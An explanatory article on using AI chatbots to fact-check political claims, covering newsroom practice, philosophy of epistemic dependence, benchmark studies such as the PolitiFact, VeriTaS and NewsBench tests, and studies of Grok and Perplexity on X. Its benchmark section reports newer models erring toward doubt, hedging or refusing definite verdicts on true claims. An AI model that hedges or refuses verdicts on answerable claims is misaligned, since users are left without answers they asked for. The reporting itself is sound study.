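# Relying on chatbots to fact-check political claims

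## How a chatbot checks a claim, and what it means to depend on one

Political fact-checking means finding out whether a factual claim by a politician or other public figure is true, and publishing the answer with the evidence. News organisations and specialist groups do most of it. Many people now ask a chatbot instead, a program such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Grok that uses a large language model to answer in ordinary language. Either way, the result is a verdict, such as true, false, mixed or cannot tell.

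In his State of the Union address on 24 February 2026, President Donald Trump said that "zero illegal aliens have been admitted to the United States" over the previous nine months. Several news organisations checked the claim and disagreed about it, even though it looks easy to check. It contains a number and a time span, and the government keeps records of what happens at the border.

### The claim in a newsroom

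A fact-checker first needs a statement that evidence could settle. Trump also said in the speech that "our spirit is restored", which no record would settle. Fact-checkers use news judgement to choose among the remaining statements. Angie Drobnic Holan of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, told the American Press Institute that some checks begin with a remark the staff heard and found interesting.

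The next step is to find evidence. PolitiFact encourages its writers to look for nonpartisan data, often from government agencies, according to Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact checking*. For the border claim, PolitiFact used the count of "encounters", the times officers meet people trying to cross the southern border illegally. Officers recorded nearly 10,000 in January 2026, down from more than 61,000 a year earlier. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also stated that the Border Patrol had released no migrants into the country to await court proceedings during the period.

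The recorded encounters show that people still arrive at the border, but not whether any of them got in. The statement about releases comes from the department whose work Trump was praising. Neither record includes people who cross unseen. So the checker has to decide what "admitted" meant. Fox News took Trump to mean that the Border Patrol was detaining or deporting people instead of releasing them, as the Biden administration had. On that reading, the claim matches the department's account. But a listener who thought Trump meant that nobody was getting in at all was left with a false belief.

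At PolitiFact, the writer proposes a rating and a panel of at least three editors decides. The scale has six ratings, from True down to Pants on Fire, which PolitiFact reserves for the most ridiculous falsehoods. The article lists its sources, so a reader who disagrees with the rating can check the evidence and reach a different conclusion.

The last step is correction. The International Fact-Checking Network, the main professional body, requires its members to have a public corrections policy, and the border claim shows why one is necessary. After the speech, the Washington Examiner published *DHS releasing some illegal border crossers into US*, in which four sources described releases of people the Border Patrol had arrested, though far fewer than under Biden. Any verdict that had relied on the department's "zero" then needed rechecking.

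### The same claim in a chatbot

A chatbot can draw on two stores of information. The first is what the model recalls from training. Developers train a language model by having it predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of numerical weights to improve the predictions. Those weights hold whatever the model can recall afterwards. The writing ends at some date, and if that date is in 2025, the weights contain nothing about the speech or the January 2026 figures. The model can still produce a fluent answer from older figures, which describe the border when conditions were different.

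Early chatbots checked claims only from memory, using what they had learned in training. In *Can ChatGPT fact-check?*, Abels (2023) gave ChatGPT 40 claims that PolitiFact had already rated, and ChatGPT gave the same rating for half of them. Its knowledge was out of date and its answers were inconsistent. Models have improved enormously since then, but what they learn in training still stops at a certain date. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, found that newer models also did poorly from memory and did better when given good evidence.

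Chatbots get that evidence through retrieval, which means looking up documents, usually by web search, and using them to write the answer. The model writes search queries, a search engine returns pages, and the software gives the model passages from those pages along with the user's question. The GDELT Project's *Legislative Experiments With Gemini* describes a test of this procedure on Trump's speech. Staff at the project, which monitors news, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the transcript and asked for every factual claim in it, both in the original words and in a "codified" version. They deliberately left the form of that version up to Gemini, which rewrote each claim as a sentence that could stand alone. They then had Gemini check the claims with live Google searches. It reached a firm verdict on 84 major claims, rating 59 as supported and 25 as unsupported. Nobody checked those verdicts by hand,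 so the figures don't show how accurate Gemini was.

A checker that changes a claim when rewriting it ends up checking a different claim. Trump spoke of the "typical" balance in a 401(k), the common American retirement account. Gemini changed this to the "average" balance, which a small number of very large accounts can pull upwards. It also changed "stacked" police and military forces to "fully staffed" ones. It kept the border claim almost word for word, which left "admitted" just as ambiguous.

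The search results matter at least as much. GDELT ran its test more than a day after the speech, and in some cases Gemini found fact-checks that news outlets had already published. Grok, the chatbot of the social network X, also draws on human checkers. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) examined a year of Grok's replies that mention Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking organisation. NPR (2025) described a report which found that Grok refers to Community Notes. These are short, sourced notes by X users that appear under a post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find them helpful. An impressive chatbot verdict may therefore summarise work that people did the day before. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, allowed for this in the tests it began in February 2026 by having its reporters question the chatbots just before publishing their own articles.

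The model then writes the answer one fragment at a time, usually choosing each fragment with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. No panel votes on the result. Links to sources help a user who opens them, but the linked page may not support the sentence beside the link. DW's *Fact check* (2025), from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, describes a BBC study of February 2025 in which four assistants answered news questions from BBC articles. Of the quotations, 13% had been altered or did not appear in the cited article. Errors are also harder to correct, because a newsroom can amend an article for every later reader, while an answer in someone's private chat stays as it was.

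Even the same model can give different answers depending on how people use it. In the consumer app, the company adds standing instructions, decides when to search, and may bring in the user's earlier conversations. Programmers can instead query the model directly through the API, where they choose the version, write the instructions and switch search on or off themselves. On X, users have been able to tag Grok in replies since March 2025, and it answers publicly, using the post and its thread as context. Full Fact's staff could not tell which version of a model app users were getting, so they ran their tests through the API. This makes the tests easier to repeat, but the results may differ from what an app user would have seen.

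### Why there is often no answer key

ABC News rated the border claim "False, but crossings are down drastically". The BBC and Breitbart, which seldom agree, both rated it "mostly true", according to AllSides, a site that compares coverage across the political spectrum. These verdicts rest on many of the same facts. Most of the disagreement is over the meaning of one verb and how much credit to give a statement that is literally false but reflects a real change.

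Checkers also differ over whether to fault a speaker for a correct number that can mislead because it covers a flattering period. When Trump said that core inflation had fallen to 1.7% in the last three months of 2025, Breitbart rated the claim "true", while the BBC added that inflation over the last twelve months was 2.4%. Some claims depend almost entirely on interpretation. In Fast Company's *4 AI chatbots tried to fact-check Rubio on Iran. They couldn’t agree* (2026), Grok, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT gave four different answers about Secretary of State Marco Rubio's statement of 30 March 2026 that American objectives in the Iran war were exactly those that Trump had set out on 28 February. Whether the objectives count as the same depends on how finely one compares the two lists.

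Disagreement between fact-checkers makes it harder to score a chatbot. A chatbot that called the border claim mostly true would have passed a test based on the BBC's verdicts but failed one based on ABC's. A reasonable yardstick is how often professional fact-checkers agree with each other. A chatbot that agrees with them about as often as they agree among themselves is doing as well as such a test can show.

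### Taking another's word

Almost everyone who reads a verdict on the border claim will take somebody's word for it rather than go through the border statistics. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) gives the standard philosophical account of this. Person A has evidence for a proposition p. B has none, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. B's reasons are about A, chiefly that A has carried out the inquiry needed to judge p, and they add nothing to the case for p itself. Epistemic dependence is believing something on another's word without being able to check the reasons oneself.

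Hardwig thought it perfectly rational to rely on what other people know, and often more rational than thinking everything through alone. A person could perhaps gather the evidence for any one of their beliefs, but not for all of them, and someone who tried would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Scientists rely on each other too. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

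A chain of trust, however, has to end with someone who holds the evidence. For the border claim, it may run from the user to a chatbot, then to a news article, then to DHS, which has the records but also an interest in the answer. Hardwig allowed that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who is biased or acting in bad faith. He observed that such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to the expert's peers, because laypeople, unlike peers, mostly cannot test the argument itself. When experts are divided, he advised suspending belief, or else admitting that one's belief has no rational basis.

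It isn't clear that a chatbot can fill the role of A, the expert in Hardwig's argument. His experts become experts through long and systematic inquiry. A model makes no inquiry into a claim when it answers from memory, and only a short one when it searches. It is more like the service station attendant in Hardwig's paper, whom drivers believe when he says the oil is fine, even though they don't consider him an expert. But drivers know roughly how oil is checked and how the check could go wrong. Few users know this about a chatbot's answers, so their good reasons for believing them have to come from elsewhere.

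In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked whether a novice who cannot judge a subject can still be justified in trusting one apparent expert over another when the two contradict each other. He thought it possible, though hard, and listed five kinds of evidence the novice could use: the arguments each expert offers, the agreement of other experts, third parties' appraisals of the experts (including credentials), signs of self-interest or bias, and past track records.

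Some of these clues transfer badly to chatbots. A novice who cannot follow the arguments may still notice who answers objections quickly and smoothly. Goldman already distrusted this clue, since well-coached witnesses can do the same, and a language model answers this way on every subject, however weak or strong its evidence. Counting how many sources agree is risky too. In Goldman's example, a guru's devoted followers add nothing to the guru's opinion, and a rumour does not become more credible with each person who repeats it. Media Bias Fact Check (2026) also rated the border claim "mostly true", but it republishes other organisations' fact-checks after a review of its own, so its rating may not count as a full third vote alongside the BBC and Breitbart. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, rejects the general rule that agreement without independence is worthless. This case seems to support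 him, because a reviewer who would have caught a gross error does add something, though less than a fresh investigation would. The same doubt about independence arises when several chatbots agree after reading the same article.

Track record is the most promising of the five. A user can rarely build one alone, but researchers can, by testing a system on many claims with known answers and counting how many it gets right.

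Such counts also make it possible to distinguish dependence from overreliance, which is accepting an answer more readily than its reliability warrants. If a chatbot is right about nine political claims in ten, a user can reasonably depend on it by treating its verdicts as probably right, but treating them as settled is overreliance. Users also overrely if they trust the chatbot as much on this morning's news as on the old, thoroughly debunked myths it got right. Tommaso Canetta of the Italian fact-checking project Pagella Politica made a similar distinction in May 2025, when he told DW that chatbots can be useful for very simple checks but that people should not trust them entirely.

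### How many people ask

The best figures on use come from the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026, which is based on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Its chapter on standalone chatbots, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, puts weekly use for news at 10%, up from 7% in 2025. Only 1% call a chatbot their main source of news. Use is higher among the youngest respondents (17%) and at both political extremes (16% on the far left, 15% on the far right). Press Gazette noted, however, that use for news is not rising in Britain or the United States.

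A third of those who get news from chatbots ask them to assess how reliable a news source is, which comes to roughly three in every hundred people. Asking about a source differs somewhat from asking whether a politician's claim is true, so the number who do the latter remains uncertain. Meanwhile, some platforms have cut back on professional fact-checking. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its partnership with third-party fact-checkers and adopt notes by ordinary users (Glauser, 2026, *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*).

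Among people who use chatbots for news, 44% trust the news chatbots provide, compared with 17% of non-users. That level of trust is not in itself overreliance, and many users do seem to look further. Across 27 markets, 4% of all respondents told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source. Since only 9% use chatbots for news, that is roughly four in ten users, if they report their habits accurately. Chatbot users were also more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they clicked to check the news.

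## Fifteen models tested on 6,000 PolitiFact claims

PolitiFact's archive holds thousands of rated claims that can be used to measure a chatbot's track record. DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2025) used it to test 15 language models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They posted a preprint in November 2025 and published the paper in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. The models were old by then, as those with dates in their names run from July 2024 to March 2025.

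### The claims and the four conditions

The researchers collected every PolitiFact check from the site's launch in 2007 to October 2024. They dropped items that rated a politician's change of position and some that their software could not process, which left 24,611 claims. They gave the cheaper models half the claims from each year, and gave half of those to the reasoning and search models, which cost more to run. The scores below are for the 6,137 claims on which every model returned a usable answer. These include a congresswoman's statement that two government shutdowns each cost the economy billions (True) and Facebook posts saying that all McDonald's fries come from potatoes grown on Bill Gates's land (False).

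Each model received the claim, the name of whoever made it, and a short definition of each of PolitiFact's six ratings: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire. It could also answer "Not enough information". The researchers queried the models through APIs, started a new conversation for every claim and set the randomness of the answers to zero.

The researchers compared four conditions. Plain models answered from memory, as did reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Search models could look things up on the open web, using each company's default settings. In the curated condition, the researchers had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, summarise PolitiFact's articles, and every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. Software turned each summary into a list of numbers representing its meaning, found the three,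 six or nine summaries closest to the claim, and added them to the prompt. Two people compared 100 summaries with the original articles, and the stricter of them found minor inaccuracies in three.

### How macro F1 works

The study's main measure is macro F1. Accuracy, a simpler measure, is the share of claims a model gets right, but a model can score well on it without checking anything. If 80 of 100 claims are false and 20 are true, a model that answers "false" every time is 80% accurate.

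Macro F1 is the average of a model's F1 scores for each label. Precision is the share of the model's uses of a label that are correct. Recall is the share of claims deserving that label that receive it. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. For "false", the model above has a precision of 80/100 = 0.8 and a recall of 80/80 = 1, so its F1 is 1.6 ÷ 1.8, or about 0.89. It never answers "true", so its recall and F1 for that label are 0. Its macro F1 is the average of 0.89 and 0, about 0.44.

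Accuracy can also be misleading on the PolitiFact set. PolitiFact rated 1,931 of the 6,137 claims False, so a model that always answered "False" would be 31% accurate but have a macro F1 of only 0.08. GPT-4o, answering from memory, was only 27% accurate, but its macro F1 was 0.26 because it also got some claims right under other labels. Macro F1 ignores the order of the labels, though, so rating a True claim Mostly True counts against a model as much as rating it Pants on Fire.

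### Scores by condition

The table gives each model's macro F1. The curated condition uses six summaries. The total of 15 models counts OpenAI's search versions separately.

| Model | From memory | Web search | Curated summaries | Search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | – | 0.91 | – |
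| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.27 | – | 0.90 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 0.25 | – | 0.87 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 0.25 | – | 0.80 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | – | 0.89 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | – | 0.89 | – |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | – | 0.84 | – |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.15 | – | 0.64 | – |
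| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 | – |

Every model did badly without search or curated summaries. Reasoning helped o1 somewhat and the others hardly at all, and Flash Thinking scored slightly below ordinary Flash. Search nearly tripled GPT-4o's score but lowered Gemini's. Curated summaries raised the scores of all but the two smallest models to 0.80 or more.

The summaries raised macro F1 by an average of 233% across 35 comparisons, in large part because the starting scores were low. The increases ranged from 21% for GPT-4o Search (0.76 to 0.92) to 351% for Llama 3.2 11B (0.15 to 0.66, with nine summaries). The 21% figure is more relevant to someone whose chatbot already searches well.

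### What the scores measure

GPT-4o's macro F1 of 0.26 reflects how well it chose among six ratings, some of which are very close together, such as False and Pants on Fire. The score does not mean that it mistook truth for falsehood three times in four. DeVerna and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which GPT-3 was right about nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims when it only had to choose between true and false. On the full scale, it got between 10% and 47% right, depending on the rating.

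A bigger problem with the curated condition is that the right summary came with the verdict attached. That summary was among the first three in 96% of cases and among the first six in 98%, so a model could score well by finding the summary that matched the claim and copying the rating. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information rather than by reasoning over it. Their results support the point about access but are much weaker evidence about reasoning, because no condition supplied PolitiFact's evidence without its conclusion. Lu and Setiawan (2026) report in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* that older datasets had a similar flaw, since their "evidence" often came from the article that announced the ruling.

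Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the use of evidence in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*. When they replaced passages retrieved by software with ones that human annotators had marked as relevant, the accuracy of the verdicts rose by 14 to 22 points. In the PolitiFact study, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 59 points, from 27% to 86%, when it received summaries. GPT-4o started with no evidence, but some of the difference between the two gains probably comes from the verdicts in the summaries.

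Finding and applying an existing check is still useful, because politicians repeat themselves and old rumours come back. But GPT-4o Search, given six summaries, correctly rated 97% of Half True claims and only 64% of Pants on Fire claims. It probably rated most of the other Pants on Fire claims False. A more worrying problem is that models often gave a rating even when the right summary was missing and they should have answered "Not enough information". Missing summaries were rare in this test, but outside it users may well ask about claims that no one has checked yet.

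Nearly all the claims are older than the models, so the training data may have included PolitiFact's verdicts on them. The researchers found that scores were fairly stable from year to year, but there were too few recent claims to show much about how the models would handle new ones. Lu and Setiawan tested for remembered outcomes more directly by giving Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, 2,554 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims with human verdicts, and then the same claims with the names blanked out. Accuracy fell only from 71% to 68%, but the share of true claims the model recognised fell from 42% to 13%, and its macro F1 fell from 0.64 to 0.50. It had shifted towards calling everything false, which would also have been 68% accurate. Remembered outcomes may explain only part of the drop, because nobody can properly check a claim with the names removed. Any remembered verdicts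 in the PolitiFact test would have raised the scores, yet the models still did poorly when answering from memory.

### Why web search helped some models and not others

PolitiFact's articles are free to read online, so in principle search could have given every model what the curated database did. GPT-4o Search linked to the matching PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers and to no page in 36%. GPT-4o mini Search was similar. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a link in 14 of its 6,137 answers, and Flash Thinking in none. A model can search without showing a link, but both Gemini models scored lower with search on, so whatever they found did not help. DeVerna and colleagues suggest the difference lies in how a system writes its queries, which pages it favours and how it uses their content.

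Poor evidence can make a model less accurate than it would be with none. GPT-4o mini scored 0.89 with the summaries alone, but its search version scored 0.81 with the same summaries. Usmanova and colleagues also found that Llama models judged social-media claims about climate less accurately when given passages from an automatic search of scientific abstracts.

The OpenAI models cited fact-checking sites most often, followed by news outlets and government sites. PolitiFact was the most cited source, and FactCheck.org, Snopes, Wikipedia, the Associated Press and CNN were also prominent. NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites for reliability, classed nearly 99% of the sources as generally credible, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center. The sources also leaned left, even with PolitiFact excluded. This measure of political leaning is based on who shared each site on Twitter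 between 2011 and 2022, so it describes a site's audience and may not match the slant of its articles. DeVerna and colleagues leave open whether the lean comes from the models, the search systems or the supply of reliable pages. Whatever the cause, a conservative user may distrust the resulting verdicts.

Search has improved greatly since then, but finding the right page is still the weak point. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 on multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories. The best four scored above 90%. More than 70% of errors came from missing the relevant source or finding the wrong one, and models that found the right source usually answered correctly. Without search, accuracy fell to between 51% and 61%.

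Finding the right page does not help if the model does not read it. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, on facts that had changed after its training. In 54% of the cases where it searched, it answered from the short extracts on the results page without opening a link. Asked on 8 August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, it ran one search, opened no links and said yes, citing the company's own site, although Chriss's successor had taken over on 1 March. Such failures were uncommon, and Luna still got 93.5% of the plain questions right.

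The same paper tests supplied evidence more cleanly than the PolitiFact study does. The open model Gemma 4 (31B) endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the right Wikipedia page among search results. When Walters and colleagues put that page in the prompt, it endorsed none. The page contained the relevant fact but no ruling on the claim, so the model had to compare the two itself. But claims about transfers between football clubs are simpler than most political claims.

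### Newer models on newer claims

The 2026 benchmarks (standard test sets with an answer key) use different claims and scales, so their scores can't be compared directly with 0.26 or 0.76. The most useful is *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026), which adds 1,000 claims every quarter from professional fact-checkers around the world. The claims cover politics and many other topics, and many include images or video. Those from the first three months of 2026 are later than the training data of every model tested. The rules also bar any page published after the claim, so a model with search has no fact-check to copy and must judge the claim itself.

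The answer key places each claim on a scale from −1 (false or misleading) to +1 (sound). The table shows how often each model placed a claim in the same band of the scale as the key, first using three bands and then seven.

| Model | From memory, 3 bands | With search, 3 bands | With search, 7 bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.4% | 90.5% | 67.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 89.6% | 60.8% |
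| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 82.9% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.0% | 77.1% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o | 45.3% | 59.6% | 38.4% |

The finding that search helps only moderately is out of date. The best 2026 models reached about 90% with search, some 30 points above GPT-4o on the same claims, and search now helped both Gemini models. Models still need good evidence, as Claude's 27-point gain shows.

Models also still struggle with fine-grained ratings, though the difficulty may come as much from the ratings as from the models. Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 90.5% to 67.2% when the scale went from three bands to seven. People who applied the same scheme to about 200 claims matched the key 97.5% of the time with three bands but only 69% with seven, which is close to Gemini's result.

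The answer key has weaknesses. Four language models produced it from the fact-checkers' articles. Fact-checkers also seldom publish checks of wholly sound claims, so most of the sound half consists of false claims that a model rewrote to be accurate. Still, the test confirms the worry about old claims. On a sample going back to 2020, with search off, the models erred markedly more often on claims dated after their training data ended. Using only newer claims does not entirely remove the problem. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) reports that some newly checked claims concern past events or established policies, which a model can judge from its training.

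The newer models also tend to err toward doubt. Without search, Gemini 3.1 Pro made nearly all its errors on sound claims, apparently because it rejected events missing from its training data. *LiveFact* (2026), another benchmark, gave GPT-5.2 fake claims along with evidence that contradicted them. It called only three of them real, or 0.22%, and most of its errors were refusals to give a definite verdict. Excessive caution may also explain GPT-5.2's 22.8% in the table, since a model that hedges will often choose the right third of the scale but the wrong seventh. These models are more likely to doubt a true but surprising report than to tell a user that a fabrication is true. Claims that used to be true, like the one about PayPal, are an exception.

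*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in a test limited to political and current-affairs questions. The researchers built an automatic checker from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, gave it web access, and compared its verdicts with those of experts on about 300 claims from chatbots' answers. It scored a macro F1 of 0.69 with two labels and marked too many claims false. About 80% of the claims were true, the reverse of the worked example, so a checker that always said "true" would have had higher accuracy (80% against 74%) but a macro F1 of only 0.44.

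The experts often disagreed as well. Their agreement was 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Most of the disagreement was about how strict to be. For example, experts could reasonably differ over how much support "most" requires in the claim that "most states" openly see a serious legitimacy problem in the structure of the UN Security Council. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the checker had called false and the experts true. They agreed with the checker or found real ambiguity in 60% of these claims. The checker's score of 0.69 against the experts' ratings may therefore understate how well it did.

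Wilde and colleagues used this checker on answers from four chatbots, with search available, as of 10 May 2026. It found at least one false claim in 8.9% of answers from GPT-5.5, 24.6% from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 41.1% from Claude Opus 4.7 and 42.9% from Grok 4.3. On election questions, the combined rate for the four was nearly 36%, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). These rates sound worse than they are because a typical answer contained between 11 and 19 separate claims, and even for Claude only 4.3% of claims were marked false. The checker was also too strict, which inflates the rates further. GPT-5.5's lead should be treated with some caution because GPT-5.5 was part of the checker that graded it.

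## Millions of requests to Grok and Perplexity on X

Professional fact-checkers chose most of the claims in the tests described so far. On X, users choose the claims by tagging Grok or AskPerplexity, a similar bot from the AI search company Perplexity, under a post they doubt. The post, the question and the answer usually stay online, so researchers can see what people ask and how the bots answer.

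### What people ask

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, tried to collect every English-language fact-checking request to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. Their title is the standard wording of a request. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported that it was the most common message to Grok in the six months after the bot arrived on X. It was used in 447,083 posts to ask about somebody else's post. Including other wordings, the total was almost 1.4 million in the version of the paper that Indicator described in January 2026.

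The total has changed with each revision. The February 2026 version reported 1,671,841 requests, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, which implies about 22 million interactions. The newest version, from September 2026, has two more authors and a new title, *Fact-checking using AI*. *Fact-check? True!* (Wack and Warren, 2026), a study of Grok discussed below, gives that version's total as 1,555,275. Most of the requests concerned politics, economics and current events.

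In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied all types of requests to Grok, in any language. They used a language model to sort a random sample of 169,137 exchanges by the purpose of the prompt. The exchanges took place between 7 March and 28 May 2025, the bot's first months on X. Requests for information made up 36.6% of the sample, and requests to verify something made up 17.8%. The verification share is more than twice the 7.6% that Renault and colleagues found, probably because the two teams covered different languages and months and defined fact-checking differently. Some users wanted support in an argument (12.5%) or a joke (9.9%). Politics came up in 38% of the exchanges, more than any other topic.

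Few of these users seemed to ask regularly. In the sample, 76.8% had asked Grok only once and 1.46% had asked five times or more. Those figures understate repeated use, since a random sample will miss most of the other questions a regular user asked. The sample also dates from a time when Grok was still new to the replies. By March 2026, tens of thousands of users were asking Grok for fact-checks every day, according to *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026), which introduced a public tracker of the posts that attract the most requests.

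Few people other than the person asking see a typical answer. The median reply from Grok had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies, so a typical answer informs or misleads few of the people who saw the original post. Answers also come late, because users who wanted something verified typically asked about six hours after the post appeared. Grok itself took a median of 2.7 minutes to respond in the spring of 2025 and 59 seconds by early 2026.

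### Agreement between the bots, and with fact-checkers

Users asked both bots about many of the same posts, so Renault and colleagues could compare the answers. In the February version, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one called the claim true and the other called it false. On the remaining third, one bot gave a clear verdict and the other gave something in between.

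When two bots contradict each other outright, at least one is wrong. The 13.6% figure therefore means that their average error rate is at least about 7%. The real rate is probably higher, because both bots can make the same mistake, and comparing their answers would not reveal it.

Renault and colleagues measured how often the bots were right by comparing them with professional fact-checkers. The results changed a good deal between versions.

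| Version of the paper | Posts rated | Bots' agreement with fact-checkers | Agreement among fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 100 | Grok bot 54.5%, Perplexity bot 57.7% | 64.0% |
| September 2026 | 188 | Grok-3 57.9% | 59.3% |

The last column shows how often the fact-checkers agreed with one another, as a benchmark for the bots. In the September version, three fact-checkers hired by the researchers rated each post as true, false or uncertain. A bot that picked one of the three labels at random would agree with them a third of the time. Even with training and time, the fact-checkers agreed with one another on fewer than six ratings in ten. Grok-3 agreed with them on 57.9%. The other 42.1% includes cases where a fact-checker chose "uncertain" and Grok-3 gave a firm verdict, or the reverse, and cases where the fact-checkers also disagreed with one another, so it should not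 be read as Grok-3's error rate.

In February the bots appeared clearly worse than people. Grok's agreement rate was 9.5 points below the rate among fact-checkers, a statistically significant difference. In the September figures, which cover nearly twice as many posts, the gap is 1.4 points, well within what chance could produce. Most of the change came from the fact-checkers, whose agreement fell by 4.7 points, while Grok's rose by 3.4. The September figures are the better ones to use because the sample is larger, but 188 posts is still a small sample for judging a system that answers millions of questions.

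The February version also tested versions of Grok available to programmers through the API. They agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot people were using on X did, and about as often as the fact-checkers agreed among themselves. All of these results are old by the standards of the field, because they describe answers from 2025. Grok has since gone through several versions, and its owner has deliberately made some changes to it.

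A bot that matches the inter-checker rate does about as well as one more fact-checker would, but a bot could in principle do better. Suppose three fact-checkers rate a post true, true and uncertain. Only one of the three possible pairs agrees, but a bot that answers "true" agrees with two of the three people. If fact-checkers agree with each other 59.3% of the time, a bot that always sided with the majority would agree with the average fact-checker on between 73% and 80% of posts, depending on how often all three gave different ratings, which is far above Grok-3's rate.

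Glauser reports that in the first version of the paper, from December 2025, the bots rated as true between 21% and 28% of the posts that Community Notes had marked as misleading. Some of these disagreements are surely errors by the bots, but others arise because note authors can object to a post whose facts are correct. Wack and Warren had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, classify 171 notes that X displayed under posts Grok had called true. In 57.3% of them, the note's author asserted that the central claim was false. In another 37.4%, the author didn't dispute the central claim but objected to its framing, added context, corrected a detail or pointed out that the claim was out of date. Nobody checked the model's classification by hand, but the split is plausible. A user who asks whether a post is true may get a correct answer and still be misled, as with the inflation figure in Trump's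 speech, which covered a flattering three months.

### How many of the doubted posts were true

Wack and Warren wanted to know how often people doubt true claims. They took a tenth of the replies on X in January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and contained one of four phrases, such as "is this true" or "fact-check this", which gave them 47,899 queries. They set aside queries about posts that had since disappeared or that were themselves replies, and recovered Grok's answer to most of the rest. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then sorted the answers into true, false, mixed and declined.

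Two people also sorted 100 of the answers. When a person and the model both labeled an answer either "true" or "false", their labels matched at least 95% of the time. There was less agreement about which answers were "mixed", a label the model used more often than either person did.

Grok called 40.0% of the posts true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to judge the remaining 2.1%. Of the 19,042 posts it called either true or false, it called 51.4% true. That share was 52.0% for posts about politics and government and between 49% and 59% for every other topic. The public seems to expect this. When Wack and Warren asked 1,000 American adults in September 2026 how often Grok says "true", the median answer was between 45% and 54% of the time.

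The share is close to half, which is also what a bot would produce by answering at random. To test for this, Wack and Warren asked Sonar, Perplexity's search-based model, to judge 600 of the queried posts without showing it Grok's answers. Excluding posts that Sonar called mixed or could not resolve, its verdicts matched 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, which would not happen if Grok were answering at random.

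This agreement is much higher than the 52.6% between the two bots in 2025, largely because it leaves out all the in-between answers. It may also overstate their accuracy, since the two models can make the same mistakes. Still, it can be used to roughly correct Grok's share of "true" verdicts. That share drops to 46.9% when counting queries instead of posts, because false posts attracted more questions. Treating Sonar's judgements as correct raises it to 50.2%, give or take about four points.

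Two features of the sample could push the share of posts that Grok called true in opposite directions, though neither moves it far from half. By August 2026, when Wack and Warren collected the posts, 11.5% of them were gone. If people are more likely to delete false posts, the remaining ones look more accurate than the full set was. The model that sorted the queries also classified 24.4% of them as rhetorical or as containing no question, such as a jibe at the person who wrote the post. Among only the sincere queries, the share rises to 53.2%.

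Professional fact-checkers publish a very different mix of verdicts. Wack and Warren examined a database of about 118,000 claims that 39 organisations checked between 1995 and 2025. Only 8% of the verdicts were "true", or 11% including "mostly true". Fact-checkers tend to pick claims that seem wrong and are spreading. One exception is Wisconsin Watch, an American news organisation that answers readers' questions with a yes or a no, and 73.7% of its checks in the database count as true. The share of true claims seems to depend heavily on who chooses what to check. A bot that must answer whatever users ask will confirm claims about half the time, far more often than most fact-checkers do.

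### What a "true" verdict is worth

The base rate is the share of true claims among those a bot checks. It affects how much a user can trust a verdict, even if the bot remains as good at checking claims as before.

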